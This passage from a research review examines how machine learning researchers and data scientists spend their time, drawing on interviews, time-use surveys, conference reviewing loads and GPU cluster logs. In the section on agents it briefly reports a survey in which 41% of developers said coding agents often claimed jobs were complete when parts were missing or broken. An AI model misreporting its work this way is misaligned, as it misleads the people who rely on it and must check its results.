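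Interviewees were happy to let software run and track their experiments, but they wanted to choose the next one themselves, which required remembering what they had already tried. One engineer had become more productive by working on a single idea for a week at a time instead of many in parallel. This supports the view that planning is important, but it also suggests that people plan through small decisions during the week, which they could easily leave out when describing a typical day.

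The biggest difference from research is the unplanned work. Six engineers described being on call, usually for one or two weeks at a time. The engineer on duty looks into alerts, opens a ticket for each problem and writes a report at the end of the shift. Most alerts are harmless, and one engineer estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Ten engineers mentioned a shared queue of bugs, which often held more than they could handle in time. At one small company, three people met every week to review the model's failed predictions.

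No single week represents a job with on-call shifts. If six colleagues rotate weekly, each is on call for about a sixth of the year. A survey about last week will capture some people's shifts, but one about a typical week may miss them completely.

### Accounts from after the arrival of agents

No published interview study seems to describe AI researchers' daily work with agents in as much detail as the 2024 interviews describe work without them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closest in its choice of interviewees. It reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of them current or former research scientists at the leading AI companies. But the questions were about whether AI will automate research, how companies might respond, and what the risks are.

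Other recent interview studies each cover one part of the work. In *Knowledge Reuse in ML Prototyping* (2026), Coban, Chrestin and Lichter asked 18 machine learning developers how they find and reuse knowledge while building prototypes. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 European practitioners, who described what has to change before a prototype can become a product.

Work at the AI companies has clearly changed since 2024. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents (Fortune, 2026). The best description of what researchers delegate to agents comes from task records rather than interviews. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI system of that name, analyses 769 records from 56 people who worked on the system. Among the 739 tasks for which it was clear whether AI played a part, it did in 713. People asked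 agents to run a cycle of training and testing on a given dataset, debug failed experiments, prepare data, and report on the state of a run. They delegated much less of the decision about what to study. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which all eight interviewees predicted that automation would start with implementation.

In a February 2026 post that Willison also quotes, Dimitris Papailiopoulos describes a change in how he finds out whether a question is worth pursuing. He used to put together a clumsy experiment himself or ask a student to run something short. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort and "a few days of GPU time" (time on the processors that run the experiment), so he still waits days for a result.

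In the survey of 203 software developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents agreed with this but also rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding, and 41% said agents often told them a job was complete when parts were missing or broken. Some developers quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) leave low-priority tasks running in the background while they concentrate on something else, and some have rearranged their work around waiting for an agent to answer.

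If researchers work in a similar way, some of the hours they spent on engineering in 2024 now go to reading an agent's code and deciding whether to believe its results. This change could make the old division between planning and engineering hard to apply, even if the working week stays the same length.

### Why the accounts don't yield time shares

One credible interview is enough to establish that an activity exists. For example, one interviewee kept a spreadsheet of training jobs, which shows that some researchers schedule runs by hand. A few good interviews can also show how activities connect, as in the account of the search for the loading fault.

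Estimating how much of their time researchers spend on engineering would take much more evidence than these eight interviews. Even if the interviewees had been a random sample of AI researchers, which they weren't, their unanimous answer would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with nearly a third of researchers disagreeing. If 69% of all researchers found engineering time-consuming, the chance that all eight interviewees would say so is 0.69⁸, or about 5%. The word "time-consuming" is also vague, and people who spend 30% and 70% of their week on engineering might both use it.

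The amount of talk about an activity also doesn't measure the time it takes. Shankar and colleagues gave each of their main themes roughly equal time, so the number of remarks about bugs partly reflects their interview plan. The longest part of Owen's interviews, at 20 to 40 minutes, covered two proposed tests, one on implementing an experiment and one on debugging. People who spend half an interview discussing code will probably give more examples of coding than of reading or meetings. Their accounts of slow engineering may still be accurate, but an interview guide built around literature searches might have given a rather different impression of how they spend the week.

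Owen calls the interviewees' time estimates "approximate and speculative" and recommends measuring researchers' time with screen recordings or something similar. An easier improvement would be to ask interviewees for a diary of the previous day instead of a description of a typical one, although eight such days would still be a very small sample.

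## Surveys of data scientists and applied practitioners

The largest surveys in which people divide their time into percentages have gone to data scientists and other applied practitioners. Their answers suggest that collecting and preparing data takes roughly 40% of the time on a project, and building models 15 to 20%. The 40% figure is well below the 80% that data scientists are popularly said to spend preparing data.

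### Time on a project

Munson surveyed 57 people between February 2010 and January 2011 for *A Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*. Munson worked at Sandia, an American national laboratory, but found the respondents through mailing lists, an online forum and word of mouth. Each respondent chose one system they had worked on and estimated the percentage of time spent on each of six steps. Munson told them to count collaborators' work but not computer time, so training a model overnight should have added almost nothing.

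| Step | Median share of project time |
|---|---|
| Collecting data (getting it to the analysts) | 20% |
| Preparing data | 20% |
| Changing how the data are represented, such as rescaling or selecting variables | 10% |
| Learning a model | 14% |
| Evaluating performance | 10% |
| Studying the model | 10% |

These are medians, so they don't have to add up to 100%. The 14% includes posing the problem, choosing an algorithm and tuning it, as well as running the training program. Few projects looked like the medians. Usually one or two steps took much more time than the rest, and the longest and shortest steps were within 15 percentage points of each other in only four of the 57 projects.

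The six steps also left out a lot of work. One respondent's percentages added up to only 27%, because planning, finding a good algorithm and publishing had taken the rest of the time. Munson scaled each respondent's percentages to total 100%, so a step that took 10% of that project would have counted as 37%. The questionnaire also had no step for turning a research prototype into industrial-strength software. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who had worked on a commercial cheque reader, commented that this took much of the time and the largest number of people.

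The data science competition website Kaggle (2018) had a far bigger sample, with 23,859 usable responses collected in one week of October 2018, mostly through its own emails, forums and social media. Kaggle asked what proportion of their time people spent on each of seven activities "during a typical data science project at work or school", and the answers had to add up to 100%. About 15,900 people answered this question.

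Business Over Broadway's *How Do Data Professionals Spend their Time on Data Science Projects* reports that data professionals spent about 40% of their time gathering and cleaning data, including 23% on cleaning. They spent 20% building and selecting models, 11% finding and communicating insights, and 9% putting models into production. The remaining 20% or so went to visualising data and "other".

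A blog post, *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data* (2020), gives much lower figures from the same survey: 11% rather than 17% for gathering data, and 15% rather than 23% for cleaning it. People who skipped the question were probably counted as spending no time on either task. Only two-thirds of the sample answered it, and two-thirds of 17% and 23% are about 11% and 15%.

### Anaconda's changing categories

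For its *2020 State of Data Science*, the data science software company Anaconda (2020) surveyed 2,360 people in more than 100 countries. Respondents spent almost half of their time loading and cleansing data, a share that *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists' Time, Survey Finds* gives as 45%. The rest went to visualisation (21%), selecting models (11%), training and scoring them (12%) and deploying them (11%). Anaconda presented the figures as a typical data professional's day, but they add up to 100% without including meetings, reading or writing, so they can only describe the technical part of that day.

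Two years later, data preparation seemed to take up a smaller share of working time. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022) surveyed 3,493 people in 133 countries and regions, who reported spending about 38% of their time on data preparation and cleansing and 13% on visualisation. VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns* gives 9% each for selecting and deploying models, and *Data Scientists on Data Science* gives 18% for selecting and training them. These activities add up to about 78%, because the 2022 list also included other work, such as reporting. The last column of the table leaves out this other work and scales the remaining shares up to 100%.

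| Activity | 2020 | 2022 | 2022, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | 45% | 38% | 49% |
| Visualisation | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| Selecting and training models | 23% | 18% | 23% |
| Deploying models | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| Everything else | 0% | 22% | left out |

After rescaling, the share for data preparation rose slightly. The rescaling assumes that people in 2020 spread their reporting time evenly over the activities on offer, which may not be true. Still, the new categories alone could explain the whole apparent fall from 45% to 38%, so the two surveys are not evidence that data preparation was getting quicker.

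The 2021 edition's figure probably falls in between, since O'Reilly's *Cleaning and Visualizing Data* quotes 39% for preparation and cleaning from Anaconda's latest report at the time. The mix of respondents may also change from year to year. Anaconda's *2021 State of Data Science Report* (2021) describes recruiting them through social media, the company's email database and its website, with a prize draw as an incentive. Some respondents were students or academics.

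### Nine kinds of week at Microsoft

Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Data Scientists in Software Teams*, asked how people spent their time in a working week rather than on a project. They invited 2,397 Microsoft employees, of whom 599 worked in data science and 1,798 subscribed to mailing lists about it. A third (793) responded, and 532 answered the question about time. Only 38% of the 793 placed themselves in the data science discipline. Many of the others were software engineers or program managers who analysed data as part of another job.

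Microsoft Research's *Appendix to Everything You Wanted to Know About Data Scientists* (2016) reproduces the questionnaire, which asks people roughly how many hours a week they typically spend on each of twelve activities, including work unrelated to data science. An earlier version asked for percentages, but Kim and colleagues switched to hours after trying it on about 20 people. They then divided each person's hours for each activity by that person's total.

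The researchers then grouped respondents who divided their weeks in similar ways. Their method picks a few respondents as examples, assigns everyone else to the example with the most similar percentages, and swaps the examples as long as this improves the fit. They tried up to twenty groups and found that nine separated people most clearly.

| Group | People | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Polymath | 156 | Spread over most activities; 10% querying databases |
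| Data preparer | 122 | 25% querying databases, 20% preparing data |
| Data evangelist | 71 | 23% discussing data with others, 12% presenting findings |
| Fifty-percent moonlighter | 63 | 47% unrelated to data science |
| Data shaper | 33 | 27% preparing data, 26% analysing it |
| Twenty-percent moonlighter | 32 | 81% unrelated to data science |
| Platform builder | 27 | 49% building systems that collect data |
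| Data analyser | 24 | 49% analysing data |
| Insight actor | 4 | 57% acting on findings, 19% presenting them |

Even the data preparers spent only 44% of the week querying and preparing data. An average over all nine groups would describe hardly anyone accurately, because it would combine people who analyse data for half the week with people who barely do any data science. The groups are probably less distinct than their names suggest, and Kim and colleagues call their comparisons between them exploratory.

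The Microsoft figures don't show what share of time goes to building models, because "analyze data" covers statistics, machine learning and data mining together. Meeting time is also hard to separate, because it falls under discussing data with others and a later question covers hours in planned meetings. Adding the two would count some hours twice.

### Where the 80% comes from

People who cite a source for the 80% usually rely on either a textbook or a company's survey. The textbook is Dasu and Johnson's *Exploratory Data Mining and Data Cleaning* (2003), which Wickham cites in *Tidy Data* for the remark that cleaning and preparing data is "often said" to take 80% of data analysis. Dasu and Johnson, who were analysts at AT&T Labs, write in the preface that exploratory data mining and data cleaning make up 80% of the effort "in our experience". They did not base the number on a survey. Their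 80% also includes exploring the data, which Kaggle's respondents might have put under visualisation or finding insights.

Similar numbers were already in circulation. Munson quotes a 1996 paper that put building the model at 15 to 25% of the overall effort, which leaves 75 to 85% for everything else. The saying may have arisen when someone shortened "everything else" to "preparing data", but this is only a guess. *Data Preparation for Data Mining* gives the figure as about 80% of "data engineering effort", which is a much weaker claim if data engineering is only part of the job.

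CrowdFlower's survey became popular through a chain of citations, which the 2020 blog post traced from an IBM marketing page to a *Harvard Business Review* article, then to an IBM blog, and finally to CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* (2016). CrowdFlower, which sold data-cleaning services, had surveyed about 80 data scientists, according to TechCentral.ie's *Data scientists bemoan status as mostly digital 'janitors'* (2016), and asked which activity took most of their time. Of these, 60% said cleaning and organising data, and another 19% said collecting data.

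Those are percentages of people, so adding them to get 79% of working time is a mistake. Suppose six out of ten data scientists spend 30% of their time cleaning data and less on any other activity, while the other four spend 10% on cleaning. Then 60% would name cleaning as their biggest activity, but it would take only 22% of the group's time on average. The blog post calls the 80% claim "bullshit" but also treats CrowdFlower's 60% as a share of time.

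CrowdFlower credited the figure of 80% of time to the *New York Times*. In the newspaper's August 2014 article *For Big-Data Scientists, 'Janitor Work' Is Key Hurdle to Insights*, Steve Lohr reported that data scientists spend 50 to 80% of their time collecting and preparing data. He attributed the range to "interviews and expert estimates", and several of the people in the article ran start-ups that sold data-preparation software. CrowdFlower's next survey, in 2017, covered 179 data scientists, according to TDWI's *How Do Data Scientists Really Feel about Their Work* (2017). Of these, 51% chose collecting, labelling, cleaning and organising data as their biggest activity.

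The best evidence that data cleaning and preparation take nearly 80% of project time is a poll by KDnuggets, a newsletter for data miners. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2003), in *Poll Results*, reported a median of around 65 to 70% among 187 respondents, a quarter of whom chose the highest band, 80 to 100%. Some data scientists probably spend four-fifths of a project this way, but the larger surveys since then suggest that it isn't typical.

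### Why the figures differ

The table compares the surveys that asked for shares of time and reported averages or medians. It includes a 2008 survey of 265 data miners by the consultancy Rexer Analytics, which Munson reproduces.

| Survey | Answers | Collecting and preparing data | Building models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets, 2003 | 187 | 65–70% | Not asked |
| Rexer, 2008 | 265 | 36% | 20% |
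| Munson, 2010–11 | 57 | 20% and 20% | 14% |
| Kaggle, 2018 | About 15,900 | 40% | 20% |
| Anaconda, 2020 | Up to 2,360 | 45% | 23% |
| Anaconda, 2022 | Up to 3,493 | 38% | 18% |

KDnuggets asked about only one activity, so respondents did not have to divide their time among several, which may be why its figure is so much higher than the rest. Another reason, according to Munson, is that many people would count changing how data are represented as preparation. Counting it that way would bring Munson's data work to roughly half of a project. Rexer's respondents could also assign time to understanding the business problem (20%) and to writing reports and presentations (15%), which Munson's could not.

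A task takes up a smaller share of the week than of project time, because not all of the week goes to projects. A "fifty-percent moonlighter" at Microsoft spends 47% of her week on work unrelated to data science, so if 40% of her data science time goes to data, that is only about 21% of her week. Even full-time data scientists have emails, training and general staff meetings that belong to no project.

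Some survey figures may also include time when a computer is running unattended. Munson told people to leave this time out, but JetBrains' *Data Science* reports that most respondents spend up to 20 hours a week training models, which may include overnight runs.

Kaggle's figures are probably the best of these for estimating how time is split on the average applied project, because the sample is by far the largest and the answers had to add up to 100%. But they are self-reports from Kaggle users, some of whom were students and may have received their data from a teacher. The Microsoft survey's question is better for estimating how a working week is split, but its answers come from a single company.

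### From applied work to research

Few of the people in these surveys do the kind of work that AI companies call research. Business Over Broadway's *Who Does the Machine Learning and Data Science Work* analyses a Kaggle survey in which more than 19,000 people selected the activities that were an important part of their role. Research that advances the state of the art of machine learning was selected by 25%, while 63% selected analysing data to influence product or business decisions. The median respondent selected two activities, so many of those who do research probably do something else as well.

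In Kaggle's 2018 survey, respondents with the job title of research scientist spent about 20% of project time cleaning data, compared with 23% for all respondents and 27% for data analysts. However, the title does not reliably identify machine learning researchers, because a biologist who uses machine learning to analyse her own measurements could also call herself a research scientist.

Machine learning researchers can avoid much of the data work by using a ready-made dataset. A researcher comparing two training methods on a standard dataset, for example, only has to download it. One of Munson's respondents complained that collecting data can be very frustrating "when you're not working on the benchmark data sets" and described having to pester people in the field for theirs. Some of the other preparation may also be unnecessary. LeCun's team spent no effort finding a good representation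 of the data, because their system learned one, as today's language models do.

Munson also sorted 299 papers from two leading 2009 conferences by the step they addressed. Papers about learning algorithms were the largest group by a wide margin, though Munson is confident only about the broad pattern because nobody else checked the sorting. In the survey, 84% of respondents likewise thought that the research community put "lots of energy" or "enormous energy" into learning models. The paper count shows which problems researchers wanted to solve, but it is weak evidence of how they spent their hours, since a researcher who published a new algorithm may have spent much longer fixing data than doing the mathematics.

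Other researchers study data itself. A researcher who wants to filter incorrect sums out of her training data spends days building the filter and reading what it removes. Most of this would count as cleaning data on Kaggle's list, and Anaconda describes cleaning data as taking time away from "real data science work", but for her this work is the experiment. Similarly, collecting and checking the questions is most of the job of writing a new test for language models. Kaggle's 40% is therefore probably too high for researchers who use standard datasets, and it could easily be too low for those who build training data or evaluations.

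All of these surveys predate coding agents. Anaconda collected its 2022 answers in April and May, several months before ChatGPT was released. Agents can now write much of the code that loads, merges and reformats data, and the developers of Atria Dawn used theirs to prepare data, among other tasks. This may have reduced the share of time that people spend on data, but they still have to find out what the data mean and whether the data are any good. Some respondents to the Microsoft survey said that documentation was scarce and out of date, and that they had to ask the people who had collected the data.

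## Reading, writing, reviewing and meetings in academic research

Surveys of professors cover the whole working week, including work that leaves little trace in code or on a cluster. Even at research-intensive American universities, professors expect to spend less than 40% of their week on research. Nearly all of these figures describe academics in general. Machine learning places an extra demand on researchers' time, because people who submit papers to its conferences also have to review other submissions, and submissions to one of the largest conferences have more than tripled in five years.

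### A professor's week

Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, surveyed professors at the 158 American institutions with the most research funding. They emailed about 131,000 people between October 2022 and March 2023, and 4,357 (3.3%) completed the questionnaire. Respondents forecast how many hours a week they would spend on each activity over the next five years. Asking for a forecast was meant to keep one unusual year from distorting the answers, but respondents could be too optimistic about how much time they would have for research.

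*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) gives average hours from the same survey.

| Activity | Hours a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including supervising other people's | 18.5 | 38% |
| Raising funds for research | 4.5 | 9% |
| Administration | 7.5 | 15% |
| Teaching and other work | 18.1 | 37% |

The share of the week that professors spend on research varies a lot. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), which uses 4,175 of the responses, it averages 39%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so it is not unusual for a professor to spend as little as a fifth of the week on research or as much as three-fifths.

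The survey counts supervision as research, so an hour helping a student fix a training run goes in the same category as an hour of the professor's own coding. The 18.5 hours of research are therefore an upper limit on hands-on work, and the survey doesn't divide them further.

Administrative hours often jump when professors get tenure (a permanent post), and research hours fall. Over the first ten years after tenure, extra teaching, administration and other duties account for about 80% of the decline in time for research and fundraising. Myers and colleagues surveyed each professor only once, so they compared different people at different career stages, and the senior professors may always have worked differently.

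The respondents' publication and grant records closely resemble those of all the professors in the survey's population, but the busiest people may still have ignored the email. The averages also combine 733 people in engineering, mathematics and related fields with historians and medical researchers, some of whom treat patients. They may not fit machine learning professors, who don't treat patients and may have more students to advise.

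The bigger gap for machine learning is that the survey covers only people with "professor" in their title. It leaves out researchers at companies and doctoral students, who often do the coding and run the experiments in a university group. Company researchers rarely teach or apply for grants, so they avoid most of the work in two of the table's four rows, but some of the time they gain probably goes to meetings and product work.

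### Grants and paperwork

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American funding agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce paperwork, has surveyed people who lead federally funded projects. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 13,453 of them, a response rate of 26%. On average, they estimated that they spent 42% of their research time on federal projects meeting requirements and 58% on active research.

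The 42% spent on administration is a share of professors' research time on federal projects, not of their whole week. More than half of that 42% is writing, with 15.4% of the research time spent on proposals and 7.6% on reports. Other administration took 5.7% before the award and 13.6% after it.

The share had hardly changed since the partnership's previous survey, in 2005. By 2018 it had reached 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, according to slides published by the National Academies, which implies about 27 hours a week of research time on federal projects. If proposals still took 15.4% of that time, they took about four hours a week, close to the four and a half hours of fundraising that Myers and colleagues' respondents forecast. The comparison mixes different years and people, but it suggests that neither figure is wildly wrong.

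Rules about human subjects and laboratory animals took by far the most time for the researchers who had to follow them. Most machine learning projects involve neither, but this may save less time than expected. The roughly 27% of respondents who dealt only with the most common requirements, such as managing money and staff, still estimated the time lost at 40%.

Astronomers and psychologists surveyed for *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015) spent an average of 116 hours on each grant proposal as lead investigator and 55 hours as co-investigator. Leading two proposals a year would take 232 hours, or between four and five hours a week. The hours people reported were unrelated to whether they won the grant.

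### Reading, writing and meetings

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for reading papers. Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* reports on an undated poll of 347 readers of *The Scientist*, who worked an average of 52 hours a week and spent more than half of that time on experiments, writing and reading combined. This combined figure doesn't show how much time they spent reading.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) compares scientists' uses of its AI system with estimates of how they divide their research time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives the estimates as 28.6% for gathering data, 27.6% for analysing it and 7.1% for generating ideas and hypotheses. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds 16% for writing and communication. It also reports that 63.4% of all working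 time goes to things other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. Writing and communication would then take about 6% of all working time, or about three hours of a fifty-hour week.

These numbers come from Althoff's (2026) *SciNet*, a database of research tasks, not from a survey. Language models wrote its task lists in the style of O\*NET, and the hours seem to be model estimates too. They leave 37% of working time for research, close to the 38 or 39% in Myers and colleagues' survey. This match doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because a language model may have learned the figure from similar surveys.

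Records of AI use do not measure how much time researchers spend on each activity. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. But a researcher can spend an afternoon on a difficult paper and ask one question about it, then send twenty messages about the wording of an abstract.

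Meetings are even harder to find in these data because they are spread over every category. A professor's conversation with a student counts as research if it is about an experiment and as teaching if it is about choosing courses, while sitting on a hiring committee counts as administration. In *Time Warp*, software developers reported spending about 12% of their week on communication and meetings. A professor who runs a large group may well spend more, but the faculty surveys wouldn't show it.

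The time of year also affects how much machine learning researchers write, because they publish mainly at conferences with fixed submission dates and do a lot of their writing just before them. Suppose the researcher who filters wrong sums out of her training data submits one paper a year and spends 80 hours writing it, all in the two weeks before the deadline. Writing takes up 80% of those two 50-hour weeks, but only about 3% of her year. If she answers a survey about "last week", she will almost always report no writing, and occasionally a huge amount.

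### Reviewing for the large conferences

Several researchers review each paper submitted to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three best-known machine learning conferences, and an area chair uses their reviews to recommend whether to accept it. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), authors sent 30,709 papers to NeurIPS in 2026, up from 21,575 the year before and only 9,122 in 2021. ICLR will probably receive more than 60,000 for its 2027 conference.

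Conferences recruit more reviewers as submissions grow, so each reviewer's workload doesn't necessarily increase. The table takes ICLR's counts for 2024 and 2025 from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) and those for 2026 from *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). The review totals for 2024 and 2025 assume four reviews per paper, because *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) finds that the number has stayed near four since 2021.

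| ICLR | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Listed reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | 21,674 |
| Reviews | About 29,000 | About 46,000 | 76,139 |
| Reviews per listed reviewer | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

ICLR's load per reviewer fell in 2025, when the conference began requiring every submission to have an author registered to review, and then rose above its earlier level. Over the same two years, the total number of reviews grew about 2.6-fold. Reviewing therefore took far more of the field's time, although each listed reviewer had only slightly more to do.

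*OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (2025) concludes from ICLR's records up to 2025 that reviewers have not kept pace with submissions. But it estimates the number of reviewers by assuming that each one writes three reviews, so it could not have detected a change in load per reviewer. The evidence of strain is better for area chairs. ICLR had 11.6 submissions per listed area chair in 2024 and 14.1 in 2025, and at NeurIPS the ratio rose from 11.2 to 13.0. *Position* (2026), an opinion paper on machine learning reviewing, argues that this sort of pressure reduces the attention each paper gets.

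How long a review takes is much less certain. Arbuzov and colleagues assume two hours for "a review done properly". In software engineering, *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that 88% of reviewers spend more than two hours on a journal paper, though journal papers can be longer than conference papers. *Execution and Evaluation* found that ICLR reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Reviewers may be spending less time on each paper, but the rule that brought in more authors as reviewers could also explain the drop in confidence.

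A rough estimate of one active reviewer's yearly hours needs several assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences reviewed for in a year | 3 | Assumed: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR |
| Reviews for each conference | 4.2 | Measured at ICLR 2026 among people who wrote reviews; assumed for the other two |
| Hours to read a paper and write the review | 3 | Assumed |
| Hours for the authors' reply and discussion | 1 | Assumed |
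| **Hours a year** | **About 50** | 3 × 4.2 × (3 + 1) |

Fifty hours is one week's work for a professor, or 2% of a 2,500-hour year. If a review takes two hours in total, the figure falls to 25 hours, and someone who reviews at that speed for only one conference spends about eight hours. Some people review far more. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates that researchers in that field write 25 to 32 reviews a year, about two-thirds of them for conferences. At four hours each, those reviews would take 100 to 128 hours, or 4 to 5% of the year, not counting any work as an area chair.

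Reviewing takes up a small part of the year, even by the higher figures, but like writing, it comes in bursts. The reviewer in the table spends about 17 hours on each conference. If she does the work within two weeks, it takes a sixth of her working time in those weeks, when she may also be preparing her own paper.

A researcher's record of her own time also omits the hours that others spend reviewing her papers. Each NeurIPS submission takes other researchers about six hours to review, based on three reviews of two hours each. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that the conference's reviewers spent 184,000 hours in 2026, three-quarters of them on papers that it rejected. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, where new reviewers start again.

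### Where the work moves when AI saves time

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, respondents estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

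The seven hours that scientists save with AI equal more than a third of the time that the average American professor expects to spend on research, though many of these scientists may do research full-time or also save time on other duties. The figure is self-reported, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that Codreanu and colleagues recruited respondents through online panels, where frequent AI users may have been overrepresented. Of the respondents who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking saves a little over five hours overall.

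A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when research speeds up. Suppose a group used to think of four hypotheses a month and test all four. With AI it thinks of eight and tests six. It now tests 50% more, but its backlog grows by two every month. If AI had helped only with testing, the backlog would have shrunk. The survey therefore suggests that, for more scientists than not, AI has sped up the supply of hypotheses more than the testing of them. The study didn't look at the quality of the extra hypotheses, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

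Codreanu and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck moving to later stages of the work. About 44% of respondents said this had happened to them over the past two years. For many scientists, these later stages involve physical work. Nearly a quarter of the sample named laboratory experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

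Machine learning groups usually test their hypotheses on computers, and AI can suggest a test and write much of its code. Codreanu expects faster discovery in fields that work this way, but points out that they still depend on access to computing power, good data and good benchmarks. For the researcher with the data filter, an agent might cut the coding from a week to a day and give her five variants of the filter to try. She would then need five training runs, and someone would have to check that each variant removes what it should.

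At universities, some of the extra work falls on reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 42% between 2025 and 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite reporting in *Science* that ties the surge to AI. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cautions that conference counts don't establish this, and growth in the number of researchers could explain part of it. But if AI helps people finish papers sooner, an author who saves six hours of writing and submits one more paper takes up about six hours of other people's time. Company researchers who don't publish don't add to reviewers' work, though their colleagues still have to read and check their results.

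## Waiting for experiments: logs from computing clusters and AI agents

Testing five versions of a data filter takes five training runs, and if an agent writes the code, a researcher may find that the runs take up most of the project's time. Computing clusters record when each job starts, when it ends and whether it succeeds, so there is much better data on how long experiments run than on how long people wait for them. Many jobs last only minutes, while a few very large ones use most of the computing power. Researchers can do other work while a job runs, so these logs are a poor guide to how they spend the week. AI agents that do machine learning research on their own usually spend most of their elapsed time on training runs and grading, partly because they do everything else quickly.

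### From submission to result

To test one version of the filter, the researcher submits a job, a script that starts her training program and specifies how many GPUs (the processors that do most of the calculation) it needs. A scheduler, the software that shares out the cluster, puts the job in a queue. Training usually can't start until enough GPUs are free at once, because they keep exchanging results. The scheduler also looks for GPUs that are close together, since these exchange data faster. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft cluster whose scheduler tried for two or three minutes to collect a suitable set of GPUs. If it failed, it tried again two minutes later. After several attempts, it accepted GPUs spread over more machines.

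The job then loads its software, data and model, and training begins. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. The job may finish normally, or the program or a machine may fail. The researcher may also cancel the job, or the scheduler may stop it to make room for a more urgent one (preemption). After an interruption, the job goes back into the queue and repeats whatever it had done since the last checkpoint. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically save a checkpoint every hour. An interruption to one of these jobs therefore wastes half an hour of training on average.

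Researchers have to run more jobs to evaluate the models they train. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested each checkpoint on about 60 datasets. One test of programming ability took just under four minutes. Loading the model and preparing the data took nearly 30% of that time, and checking the programs the model wrote took another 19%.

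Kokolis and colleagues divide the total time from a job's entry into the queue to its completion into three parts:

W = Q + R + U

A job's total time, W, is Q + R + U, where Q is time in the queue, R is productive running, and U is unproductive running, such as start-up, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work. The effective training time ratio is R/W. If a job queues for half an hour, trains productively for six hours, and loses another half an hour to start-up and one interruption, W is seven hours and the ratio is 86%. The formula doesn't include the time the researcher spends attending to the job.

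### What the cluster logs contain

Users of Microsoft's cluster mostly trained models for products, such as speech and image recognition. The Shanghai cluster's users were developing a family of large language models, and Meta's were researchers with a wide variety of projects.

| | Microsoft | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October–December 2017 | March–August 2023 | 11 months, 2023–24 |
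| GPUs | Thousands | 4,704 | About 24,000 |
| Jobs | 96,260 | About 684,000 on GPUs | About 4 million |
| Finished normally | 69% | About 53% | 60% |
| Failed | 17% | About 40% | 24% |
| Users cancelled | 14% | About 7% | About 3% |
| Scheduler stopped for a more urgent job | Not separate | Not given | 10% |

Shanghai's 53% and Meta's 3% are what remains after subtracting the published figures. Meta's outcomes are for the larger of its two clusters. The failure rates aren't strictly comparable because Microsoft's scheduler automatically retried failed jobs, and its 17% includes only those that still hadn't succeeded when the retries ran out.

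#### Queues

These studies give few figures for queueing delays. In one of the largest groups on Microsoft's cluster, 10% of single-GPU jobs waited at least ten minutes, as did 25% of jobs that needed more than four GPUs. About 80% of the waiting time arose because free GPUs were scattered over too many machines, rather than because a group had used up its share of the cluster.

In Shanghai, the smallest and shortest jobs waited longest. The laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model, and evaluation jobs shared the rest. Meta's largest jobs also had shorter waits than average, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect this is because the scheduler favoured them.

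A researcher's computing job can also stop because someone else's job fails. One job at Meta that used 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts pushed less urgent jobs off the cluster a total of 548 times.

#### Job lengths

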